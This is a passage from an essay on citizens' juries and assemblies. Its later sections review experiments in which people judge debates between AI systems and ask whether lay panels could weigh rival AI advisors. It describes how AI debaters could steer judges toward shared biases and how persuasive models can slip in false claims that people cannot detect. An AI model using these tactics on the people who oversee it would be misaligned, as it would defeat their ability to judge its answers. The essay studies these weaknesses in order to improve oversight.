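The two juries never moved in opposite directions. Majorities on both ended up in favour of five uses and against two. On the eighth, the plan for frail patients, Manchester split, with nine of its 18 jurors in favour. The agreement on the first four uses is not very impressive, because most jurors had supported them before hearing any evidence. The commercial uses are a better test. For example, only 13 of the 36 jurors supported the sepsis tool at the start, and each jury finished with 15 votes for it.

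The plan for frail patients is the exception. Six Manchester jurors went from yes to no, and nobody in York did. Both juries had heard the same witnesses, so the testimony alone can't explain this. The jurors spent much of their time discussing whether the NHS could afford the extra care and whether elderly people would find it intrusive, and that discussion may have gone further in Manchester. The final difference of four votes is also small enough to arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

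In one case, jurors seem to have made a factual mistake. Several who had at first supported the plan for emergency departments turned against it because they did not see how it could work. One York juror asked how anyone could plan for demand at a department that deals with the unexpected. Hospitals can forecast the total number of patients, which varies with the season and the day of the week, even though they cannot predict individual accidents. Other jurors opposed the plan because they suspected the government of looking for an excuse to close departments, so correcting the mistake might not have changed the vote.

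Both juries also depended on people with a stake in the result. Three of the nine witnesses worked for Connected Health Cities, whose plans the jurors were judging. One of them, Mary Tully, opened the hearing as an impartial witness and was also the study's first author. A journalist and a doctor who was also a barrister questioned the programme's supporters on the jurors' behalf, but several jurors thought these exchanges sounded rehearsed. Most jurors said the impartial witnesses had not tried to influence them, which is some reassurance, but people do not always notice when a witness leaves something out.

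An earlier pair of juries in Greater Manchester considered how much control patients should have over their records. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) reported in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* that 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the records for research, and 24 thought patients should be able to opt out. Both juries gave similar reasons, but the second was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control.

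Across these three pairs, the juries usually agreed on the broad answer and sometimes differed on a close question or a detail. But almost all the questions were about values, and the same organisers ran both juries in each pair. The results therefore support the prediction that panels repeat their verdicts, but provide hardly any evidence that panels pick the right expert.

### What happens when everyone hears the same testimony

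In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out why a group might judge better than its members do. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each has the same probability, p, of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three people who are each right 70 per cent of the time, there is a 34.3 per cent chance that all three are right and a 44.1 per cent chance that exactly two are. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, P gets closer and closer to 100 per cent as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero.

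The theorem favours citizens' assemblies if their members make independent mistakes, but the members all hear the same witnesses. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer will suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors' mistakes were independent, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

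In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Evidence is misleading if even an ideal observer who saw nothing else would draw the wrong conclusion from it, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. The model assumes that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as the ideal observer would, and that jurors misread it independently. As the jury grows, it becomes almost certain to read the evidence correctly, but its chance of being right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

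Suppose that the testimony at a hearing points to the truth 80 per cent of the time, and that each member reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. A single member can be right in two ways, by correctly reading good testimony or by misreading bad testimony:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

By Condorcet's formula, a majority of 15 members will read the testimony correctly about 95 per cent of the time. The panel's chance of being right is therefore

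0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

The table compares this panel with a hypothetical one whose members are also each right 62 per cent of the time but have separate evidence.

| Members | Separate evidence | Same testimony |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 15 | 83% | 77% |
| 99 | 99% | Just under 80% |

An assembly of 99 members that hears the same testimony is only about three percentage points more accurate than a jury of 15, and adding members cannot raise its accuracy above 80 per cent. When the testimony is misleading, a larger panel does worse because its majority follows the bad evidence more reliably. The same applies to several judges voting on one AI debate, since they all read the same arguments.

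Even a unanimous verdict leaves considerable doubt. If an outsider starts out thinking the two answers are equally likely, a nine-to-six vote by the 15 members should make the outsider about 76 per cent confident in the majority's answer. A unanimous vote should raise that only to 80 per cent. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires more confidence than the evidence can support, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough to convict.

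The model may also overestimate the members' judgement. Dietrich and List assume that members are better than a coin toss at reading every possible body of evidence, including the confusing ones. But the mock jurors who heard about PCBs trusted an eminent biochemist much more when he used jargon. If jargon or a polished speaker led each member to misread some testimony 60 per cent of the time, one member chosen at random would read it correctly 40 per cent of the time, but a majority of a 15-member panel would do so only about 21 per cent of the time, and a majority of a 99-member panel about 2 per cent.

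To get past the ceiling, organisers need more evidence rather than more members. In a hypothetical case, three panels of 15 hear different witnesses, chosen by separate teams, so one team's misleading testimony does not affect the other panels. Each panel is right 77 per cent of the time, and a majority of the three is right about 87 per cent of the time. A single panel of the same 45 people would be right just below 80 per cent of the time. Real witnesses read the same journals and often trained with the same people, so the actual gain from separate panels would be smaller.

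All these figures depend on the 80 per cent, which is invented. Nobody has measured how often testimony misleads a real panel, and measuring this would require hearings on questions with known answers.

### The luck of the draw

A panel can also go wrong regardless of the witnesses, because the lottery that picks its members sometimes draws an unusual sample of the public. If 55 per cent of the public would approve a plan after attending the hearing, a small panel will still often reject it, and two small panels will often disagree.

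| Members | Chance that the majority says no | Chance that two such panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35% | 45% |
| 99 | 16% | 27% |
| 471 | 1.5% | 3% |

On a close question, a second panel of 15 would agree with the first only about half the time, even if the organisers repeated the hearing exactly. Disagreement between two panels on such a question is therefore weak evidence that anyone did anything wrong. If the public would split 60 to 40, a panel of 15 would side with the minority 21 per cent of the time, and a panel of 99 about 2 per cent of the time.

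The Korean panel was large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain its majority. If its members were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 59.5 per cent would be about 4.4 percentage points. The commission gave a slightly smaller margin, and either one leaves the result well above half. The Irish vote of 50 to 39 on whether to replace or delete the Eighth Amendment was much less secure. If the informed public had been exactly evenly split, an assembly of that size would have produced a lead of at least 11 votes for either side about 29 per cent of the time.

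Organisers can reduce this error a little by matching the panel to the population on characteristics that predict how people will vote. Inviting more people won't remove the effect of self-selection. If those who accept the invitation are keener on a plan than those who ignore it, a panel of 471 will reproduce that difference more precisely than a panel of 15.

Large panels thus solve the problem of luck but don't correct for misleading testimony. A panel of 100 is much better than one of 15 when a town cares mainly about what its residents would want, but the extra 85 members add little when the town wants to know how high the river will rise. In the second case, the town would do better to spend the money on a third hydrologist.

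### What discussion adds

The calculations so far treat discussion as part of the evidence that members share. Discussion could help members understand the testimony, or it could spread one member's mistake to the others. The best-known case for pessimism is *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), in which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who discuss an issue tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards.

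He gives two main reasons. First, most of the new arguments that members hear will support their existing view, which is close to Mercier and Landemore's point about groups that agree from the start. Second, people want the rest of the group to think well of them, so those who find they are less enthusiastic than the others may take a stronger position to match. Neither process requires anybody to be foolish. A member who sensibly updates on every argument she hears will still be misled if most of the arguments come from one side.

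In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado, and published the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs and put them in groups, usually of six, from the same city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the people from Boulder were more liberal, those from Colorado Springs were more conservative, and views within each group were more alike.

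In a larger study, *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries to decide how much a company should pay as punishment for injuring someone. The juries' awards were usually higher than the middle figure their members had written down beforehand. Discussion also made awards for the same case vary more from jury to jury. Jurors had no scale for judging whether a serious wrong was worth $100,000 or $10 million, so a jury's award could depend heavily on who argued for a large one.

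Unlike mini-publics, the Colorado groups heard no witnesses, had no facilitator and consisted mostly of people who agreed. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, tests for the same effect in 21 deliberative polls, where organisers mix the groups at random, give everyone balanced briefings and provide moderators. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, the paper reports no regular movement towards the extremes. If anything, groups moved slightly towards the middle. Fishkin invented the deliberative poll and so has an interest in the result, but the number of groups makes the finding hard to dismiss.

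That comparison can't show which safeguard matters. A Finnish experiment comes closer. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund grouped people who agreed about the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely tended to become more extreme, while rules for respectful discussion and a facilitator reduced the effect. A good facilitator may therefore protect a panel even when the lottery has put like-minded people at the same table.

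The health-data juries show movement of both kinds. In Manchester, nine jurors opposed the health club's request at the start and all 18 opposed it at the end, as Sunstein would predict. But 16 Manchester jurors initially supported the plan for frail patients and none opposed it, and by the end nine supported it. Somebody raised objections that the majority had not considered, and the others listened. In the Korean case, members' growing conviction could reflect either learning or polarisation. To tell which, a researcher would have to check whether tables that first leaned against the reactors also moved towards finishing them.

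A group can avoid extremes without becoming more accurate. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which Joaquin Navajas and colleagues used in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). They asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires for numbers such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on a figure, and finally answered alone again.

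The average of the groups' figures was considerably more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. Even the average from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the whole audience. Discussion inside a group probably helped people throw out wild guesses and notice who had a good reason for a figure. Because the groups did not talk to one another, they made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out in the average.

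An assembly of 100 people could copy this with little extra effort. The organisers could divide the members into 20 tables, have each table agree on an estimate of how high the river will rise, and record all 20 figures before anyone speaks to the whole room. Many assemblies already use small tables, but the tables then report in turn, so a confident first speaker can influence the rest, and a secret ballot at the end does not undo that influence.

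The gain might be smaller than it was in Buenos Aires. People there had some knowledge of their own about towers and populations, and nobody was trying to mislead them. At a flood hearing, most of the tables would know only what Hale and Okafor had told them. If both hydrologists had overlooked a weak embankment upstream, all 20 tables would probably underestimate the flood, and averaging their figures would not correct the error.

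## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

The case for AI debate rests on a claim that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make in *AI safety via debate*: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proposed training AI systems through debate, rewarding whichever system a human judge finds more truthful and useful. If a good opponent can expose any lie, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and his co-authors call this an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and fail for others.

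One of their examples shows why it might hold. Suppose one system says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the other disputes the total. The first system must then give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent identifies it. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can check whether that number is prime, even if they could never have counted all the primes.

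The dispute between Hale and Okafor can't be halved repeatedly, from "25 years of readings are better than 60" down to a step that a juror can check, because each hydrologist's evidence makes a conclusion more or less likely without proving it. Irving and his co-authors accept that people often find such arguments hard to judge. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and suggest that a majority vote of several judges may work better than a single judge.

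Irving and his co-authors had tried debate on people only informally, in a game about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Researchers ran formal experiments between 2022 and 2024, mostly with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds with the story. Opposing arguments written by people did not make them more accurate, though selected extracts did. The same group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found that a second round of counter-arguments did not help either. Debate looked much better once researchers hid the story from the judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used mostly experienced human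 debaters, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. With the AI model GPT-4 as the debater, the two methods did not differ. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI debaters, as judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Hiding the story favoured debate because the judges began by mostly guessing, while the debaters had all the facts. Software also marked which quotations really came from the story, so judges could rely on them whoever supplied them. The Oregon panel had the same advantage when it read the contract between the state and a tribe, but experts who disagree about a river have no such text to quote.

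### Ten technical subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on people. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and asked them about ten technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and "mirror life", which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. They analysed the answers of 507, after excluding people who, for instance, failed an attention check. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the debates used no text hidden from the judges.

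Each question offered two statements, one true and one false. The true statement about supersonic aircraft, for instance, was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable. Judges first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed, then chose between the two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they chose again.

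Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read about 600 words at most. The judges could not question the debaters, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In the consultancy sessions, the judge could question the model.

| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
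| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a discussion between people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The second row shows the main result. Of the 92 people in that group, 38 had the right answer before the debate and 53 had it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

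But the group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. With 92 judges, the true figure after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 per cent. The people who later took part in discussions had first read the same kind of debate, so including them gives a better estimate. Of the combined 324 judges, 48 per cent were right at the start and 59 per cent were right after the debate, which is better than guessing. The debate corrected 58 people and misled 25.

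This counts against the strongest version of Levy's argument. Levy thinks that a fluent debater can defeat a real expert, but here the same model wrote both sides, so they were equally fluent, and the true side still persuaded more people. That side may have had an easier job, however, because developers train such models to be truthful. Carro and her colleagues even had to add a rule to keep the two debaters from drifting towards the same position. A system trained to win might defend a falsehood more skilfully. Khan and colleagues found that selecting debaters for persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate, but those debaters could quote the text they were arguing about.

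Consultancy did not make judges more accurate. Of its 80 judges, 41 were right before and 39 after, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The comparison with debate is less certain than it looks in the table, because so few people judged consultancy. Even when they are compared with all 324 people who read a debate, a gap as large as the one between 59 per cent for debate and 49 per cent for consultancy would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

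Carro and her co-authors also tested whether people had learned about the subject or only picked a winner. One group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. After the debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, judges had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had come to believe that supersonic airliners existed could work this out. In this group, 58 per cent were right, almost the same as in the main group, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

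### People who start with the wrong belief

Roughly half of the judges in each group held a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged this balance, sometimes by dropping responses at random. In the main debate group, the share of judges with a false general belief who chose the true statement rose from 20 per cent before the debate to 44 per cent afterwards. Among those with the correct general belief, it rose from 62 to 70 per cent.

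The debate moved the first group much further, partly because it had more room to improve. But most of its members were still wrong at the end, and people who started with a false belief did not reach 50 per cent accuracy under any of the procedures. The facts they needed were not obscure. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. Judges could settle this at once if they remembered Concorde, but otherwise had to choose between two confident assertions.

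Evenly divided beliefs also make voting look more accurate than it otherwise would. Carro and her co-authors calculated how groups would have voted, using the answers of 216 people who had already finished the experiment. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read about the same question. A simple majority was right in 45 groups. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised this to 47, which is the 65.3 per cent in the table. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting works better than a simple majority.

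There is some reason to expect that giving confident judges' votes more weight would help, since those judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, about 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those whose confidence was 75 or more. The improvement from voting is about what Condorcet's formula predicts. If each person is right 58.6 per cent of the time and makes independent mistakes, a majority of three should be right 62.8 per cent of the time, and the simple majorities were right 62.5 per cent of the time. With only 72 groups, however, such a close match is partly luck.

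The balance of beliefs within a group mattered much more than how votes were counted. The weighted vote was right 86 per cent of the time in the 36 groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, but only 44 per cent of the time in the 36 where most had started with the false one. If researchers drew groups of three from a public in which four people in five hold the false belief, about 90 per cent of the groups would have a mistaken majority. If each kind of group did as well as in the experiment, the weighted vote would then be right only about 49 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because many of these groups would have no member who started with the correct belief.

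### Talking after the debate

After reading the debate, 127 people joined online chat rooms in groups of two to four and discussed it for three to ten minutes. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator, encouraging everyone to take part and closing the session. Each person then answered again privately.

Only 13 people changed their answer, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. But average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Consultancy had also made people more confident without making them more accurate. If the 127 judgments were independent, the result would rule out a gain in accuracy of much more than five percentage points, but people in the same chat room influence one another, so the estimate is less precise.

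In another version, each person talked with two AI systems without knowing what they were. Each system was assigned one of the two statements. The share of right answers rose from 54 to 57 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

This result is disappointing for Mercier and Landemore, who expect people with different views to find the faults in one another's reasoning. The discussions may have been too short, but the groups in Buenos Aires improved after talking for about a minute. Those groups had some knowledge of their own to share and could settle on a figure between two bad guesses. Carro's judges knew little about the subjects, had all read the same 600 words, and could not compromise because they had only two options. Discussion can't supply facts that no member knows, so members might have used the time better if they could have looked things up or called the debaters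 back.

### Judges with strong views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. Half of the 68 judges, selected from 650 candidates, held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They assessed 121 factual claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, which someone who firmly believes in masks might wrongly reject.

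The debaters were copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had sources to cite. The judge could question either debater over three rounds. Most judges assessed several claims, so a small number of people judged the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate, right before and after | Consultancy, right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64%, then 71% | 63%, then 56% |
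| Sceptical | 62%, then 69% | 59%, then 64% |
| All | 63%, then 70% | 61%, then 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, so the judges' general views did not stop them from learning. Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison between debate and consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, while sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the mainstream judges' lead arose because consultancy made them less accurate, so their larger lead does not mean that they gained more from debate.

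Much of this harm occurred when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 40 per cent of mainstream judges in that position kept the right answer, compared with 61 per cent of sceptics. The reason for this difference is unclear, but people who distrust official advice may also be slower to accept an AI system's advice. Having an opponent protected the mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of consultancies.

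Judges also had a better sense of how much they knew after a debate than after a consultancy. Researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone with no information who always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debates but better than they did after consultancies.

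The final accuracy of 70 per cent is higher than in Carro's experiment, but these judges also started with higher accuracy. They could ask questions and see references, and they had lived through the pandemic. Their accuracy rose by seven points, compared with ten among Carro's 324 judges. Final accuracy in both experiments was well below the 88 per cent that Khan's judges reached with quotations from a hidden story.

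### When it is better to believe the machine

Consultancy is a harsh comparison, because the consultant argues for a false answer about half the time. Developers try to build AI advisors that are usually right, and a person who always believes such an advisor may do better than one who tries to judge it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which people seemed to benefit from a simple method of checking such an advisor. The participants had probably answered the questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the system's answer. This gives good results while people know things that the system does not, but it stops working as a check once the system knows more than they do.

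Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on simple checking methods and found no overall advantage for either method. In the main experiment, participants looked for information online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that in one experiment, arguments for both answers helped people on questions the system had got wrong. There was still no overall benefit, so the arguments may also have made people doubt some correct answers. Opposing experts had a similar effect in Levett and Kovera's court experiment, where readers came to distrust sound research as well as flawed research.

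These were not full debates, and the paper warns against drawing wider conclusions from them. They do raise a question that the debate experiments leave out. Suppose that an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time on some kind of question, and that people who read a debate about its answers pick the right side 70 per cent of the time. If the judge sides against the system, the chance that the system is right falls from 90 per cent to

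(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

The judge should still believe the system. With these figures, the debate could never justify a different decision, though it could show which answers need a closer look. The judge would have good reason to overrule the system only if it were right less than 70 per cent of the time. Carro's and Rahman's judges had no such record of accuracy to go by, because the experimenters assigned the sides.

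### Mistakes that a jury shares

Irving and his co-authors suggested using more judges, the obvious remedy if one judge is wrong four times in ten. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries for AI debates, but argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument towards the points on which people make systematic errors. A jury helps when its members tend to make different errors, but a vote can make the result worse if they share a bias.

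People seem to share weaknesses as judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 369 people in which the style of argument moved verdicts by about 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right.

When panel members all hear the same testimony, shared errors limit how much the panel gains from extra members. Voudouris adds an opponent who can make shared errors more common. Suppose each of 15 jurors is right 70 per cent of the time in ordinary debates, but only 30 per cent of the time when the argument involves a bias they all have.

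| Share of debates that touch the shared bias | One juror is right | A majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 41% |

At first the jury is much better than a single juror, but it becomes worse than one if the debaters learn to bring the bias into more than half of the debates. A test run before the debaters had learned this would give the reassuring figure in the first row. Carro's debaters did not know what their judges believed and were not trained to win them over, so the experiment can't measure how far debaters with that knowledge and training could steer their judges.

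Experiments with AI judges can show shared error clearly because researchers can run thousands of cases and use exact copies of a judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model at 89.55 per cent, because the top models made most of the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that discussion slightly lowered accuracy among seven copies of one model, from 51 to 48 per cent, but raised it from 58 to 64 per cent among seven judges with different models and assigned personalities. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent.

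That last result is a mild warning for any format that requires agreement, as the Danish conferences did. It is only mild because people differ from one another far more than copies of a model do, and none of the human groups in this research had to agree. Drawing members by lottery from the whole population also makes them less likely to all share a political bias, but it does not remove weaknesses that most people have, such as trusting experts more when they use jargon.

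### How these tasks differ from a citizens' assembly

Someone who judges an AI debate sees only arguments, the first of Goldman's five sources of evidence. Two copies of the same model have the same record and the same maker, and no third expert reports what the field thinks. Members of a citizens' assembly can ask who pays a witness, whether the witness has been right before and how many specialists agree. Levy doubts that novices can use this information well, and AI debates provide no evidence on whether they can.

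The judges also had very little time. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each, and Carro's judges read a text shorter than many newspaper articles. They could have found the answer to most of their questions with one search. The Irish members had five weekends, with time in between to look for other opinions. Time to read, check and come back with new questions might well make a panel more accurate than the judges in these experiments.

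Other differences make the assembly's task harder. Both experiments used questions with two options and a known answer, so one side always had to defend a falsehood. Real witnesses usually believe what they say, and both may be partly right. The 100-year flood might reach a height between Hale's estimate and Okafor's, and a judge who had to pick one would then be wrong either way. An assembly can ask for a range, call a third hydrologist or recommend a barrier that works under both estimates, but the experiments didn't measure how well judges do any of these things.

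Hardly any specialist would defend the false statements in Carro's experiment, either. An aviation historian would immediately reject the claim about supersonic flight, whereas two competent hydrologists can disagree about a river for years. The researchers also wrote the statements from sources such as NASA without having specialists in the ten fields check them, so a few of the verdicts counted as wrong may reflect a badly worded statement.

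Most of what assemblies decide depends on values, as the Irish votes on abortion did. An AI debate on such a question could still show which arguments people find convincing, but researchers could not score the judges' accuracy. In the factual part of an assembly's work, the debate experiments most resemble cases where two witnesses contradict each other on a checkable point and members must decide before they can check it.

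## Using citizen panels to judge rival AI advisors

Officials who ask two AI advisors the same question may get opposite answers and have no way to check either. They could have a citizen panel question both systems, much as the flood jury questioned Hale and Okafor. Nobody appears to have tried this, and current campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI have a different aim.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) joined Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, in calling for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Companies and governments each fear being the first to slow down, and the essay argues that evaluators the companies engage cannot reassure a rival. Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang two weeks later in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and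 global deliberation to feed into international AI governance, and scheduled workshops for September 2026 to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

These campaigns ask citizens to deliberate about AI. If AI advisors testified, panel members would have to decide which advisor to believe about another subject, such as a river. Goldman's five sources of evidence would still apply, but each would work differently.

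### Arguments that arrive too fast to check

In Goldman's account, a novice learns something when an expert fails to answer an objection. An AI advisor can reply to almost any objection immediately, so silence or evasion will seldom show a panel which side is weaker.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain, and rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but they were also less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to concentrate on facts and 78 per cent of the time under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the increase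 in persuasion, because telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. More probably, the models made more errors as they tried to give more facts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of a debater's messages, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could hardly tell when they were reading falsehoods, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

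Neither set of experiments included an opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They also measured opinions on policy, not judgments of fact. At a hearing with two AI advisors, neither would outpace the other, but together they could overwhelm the members with claims. If each made 37 claims and 16 per cent were false (the average in the 2025 experiments), the members would hear about 12 false claims among 74. If the replies were short and slow, the members would hear about four among 24. A panel of 12 could check 24 claims by giving two to each member. Organisers should therefore cap the length of replies as strictly as they cap speaking time.

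Warning the members would probably help less. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system talked people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did weaken it. The second result is somewhat encouraging for supporters of lay judgment, because people responded more to the content than to the delivery. But the system was arguing against conspiracy theories, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted a false case built from plausible facts.

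The timing of the vote also matters. When the 2026 researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel that votes on the last afternoon does so while the effect is near its peak. Organisers could hold a second private vote some weeks later, though by then members may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Agreement between models

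Under the two-stage procedure for separating facts from values, a referee sets aside the claims that both sides accept. This is riskier with AI advisors, because two models can learn the same mistake from the same training data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had been guessing. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right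 91 per cent of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Hiring the second advisor from a different company is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it does little. They give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

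p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one comparison, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, ρ was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones.

Suppose each of two advisors accepts a false claim 20 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would accept it 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, both would accept it about 8 per cent of the time, and with 0.36, about 10 per cent. Two advisors from the same family that each accept a false claim only 10 per cent of the time would both accept it about 4 per cent of the time. The legislature would therefore gain more from finding accurate advisors than unrelated ones.

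Members can use the same figures to work out how much to trust a claim that both advisors accept. A second, independent hydrologist as good as Hale raised a juror's confidence from 80 to 94 per cent. If the correlation of 0.26 also holds for true claims, a second AI advisor would raise it to only 89 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that a panel could use without knowing the right answer. The organisers ask each advisor, in separate conversations, whether the flood will be higher than the wall and whether it will be lower. An advisor that says yes to both must be wrong at least once, and if both advisors do this, they share an error. But an advisor that consistently gives the wrong answer will pass, so passing does not rule out a shared error.

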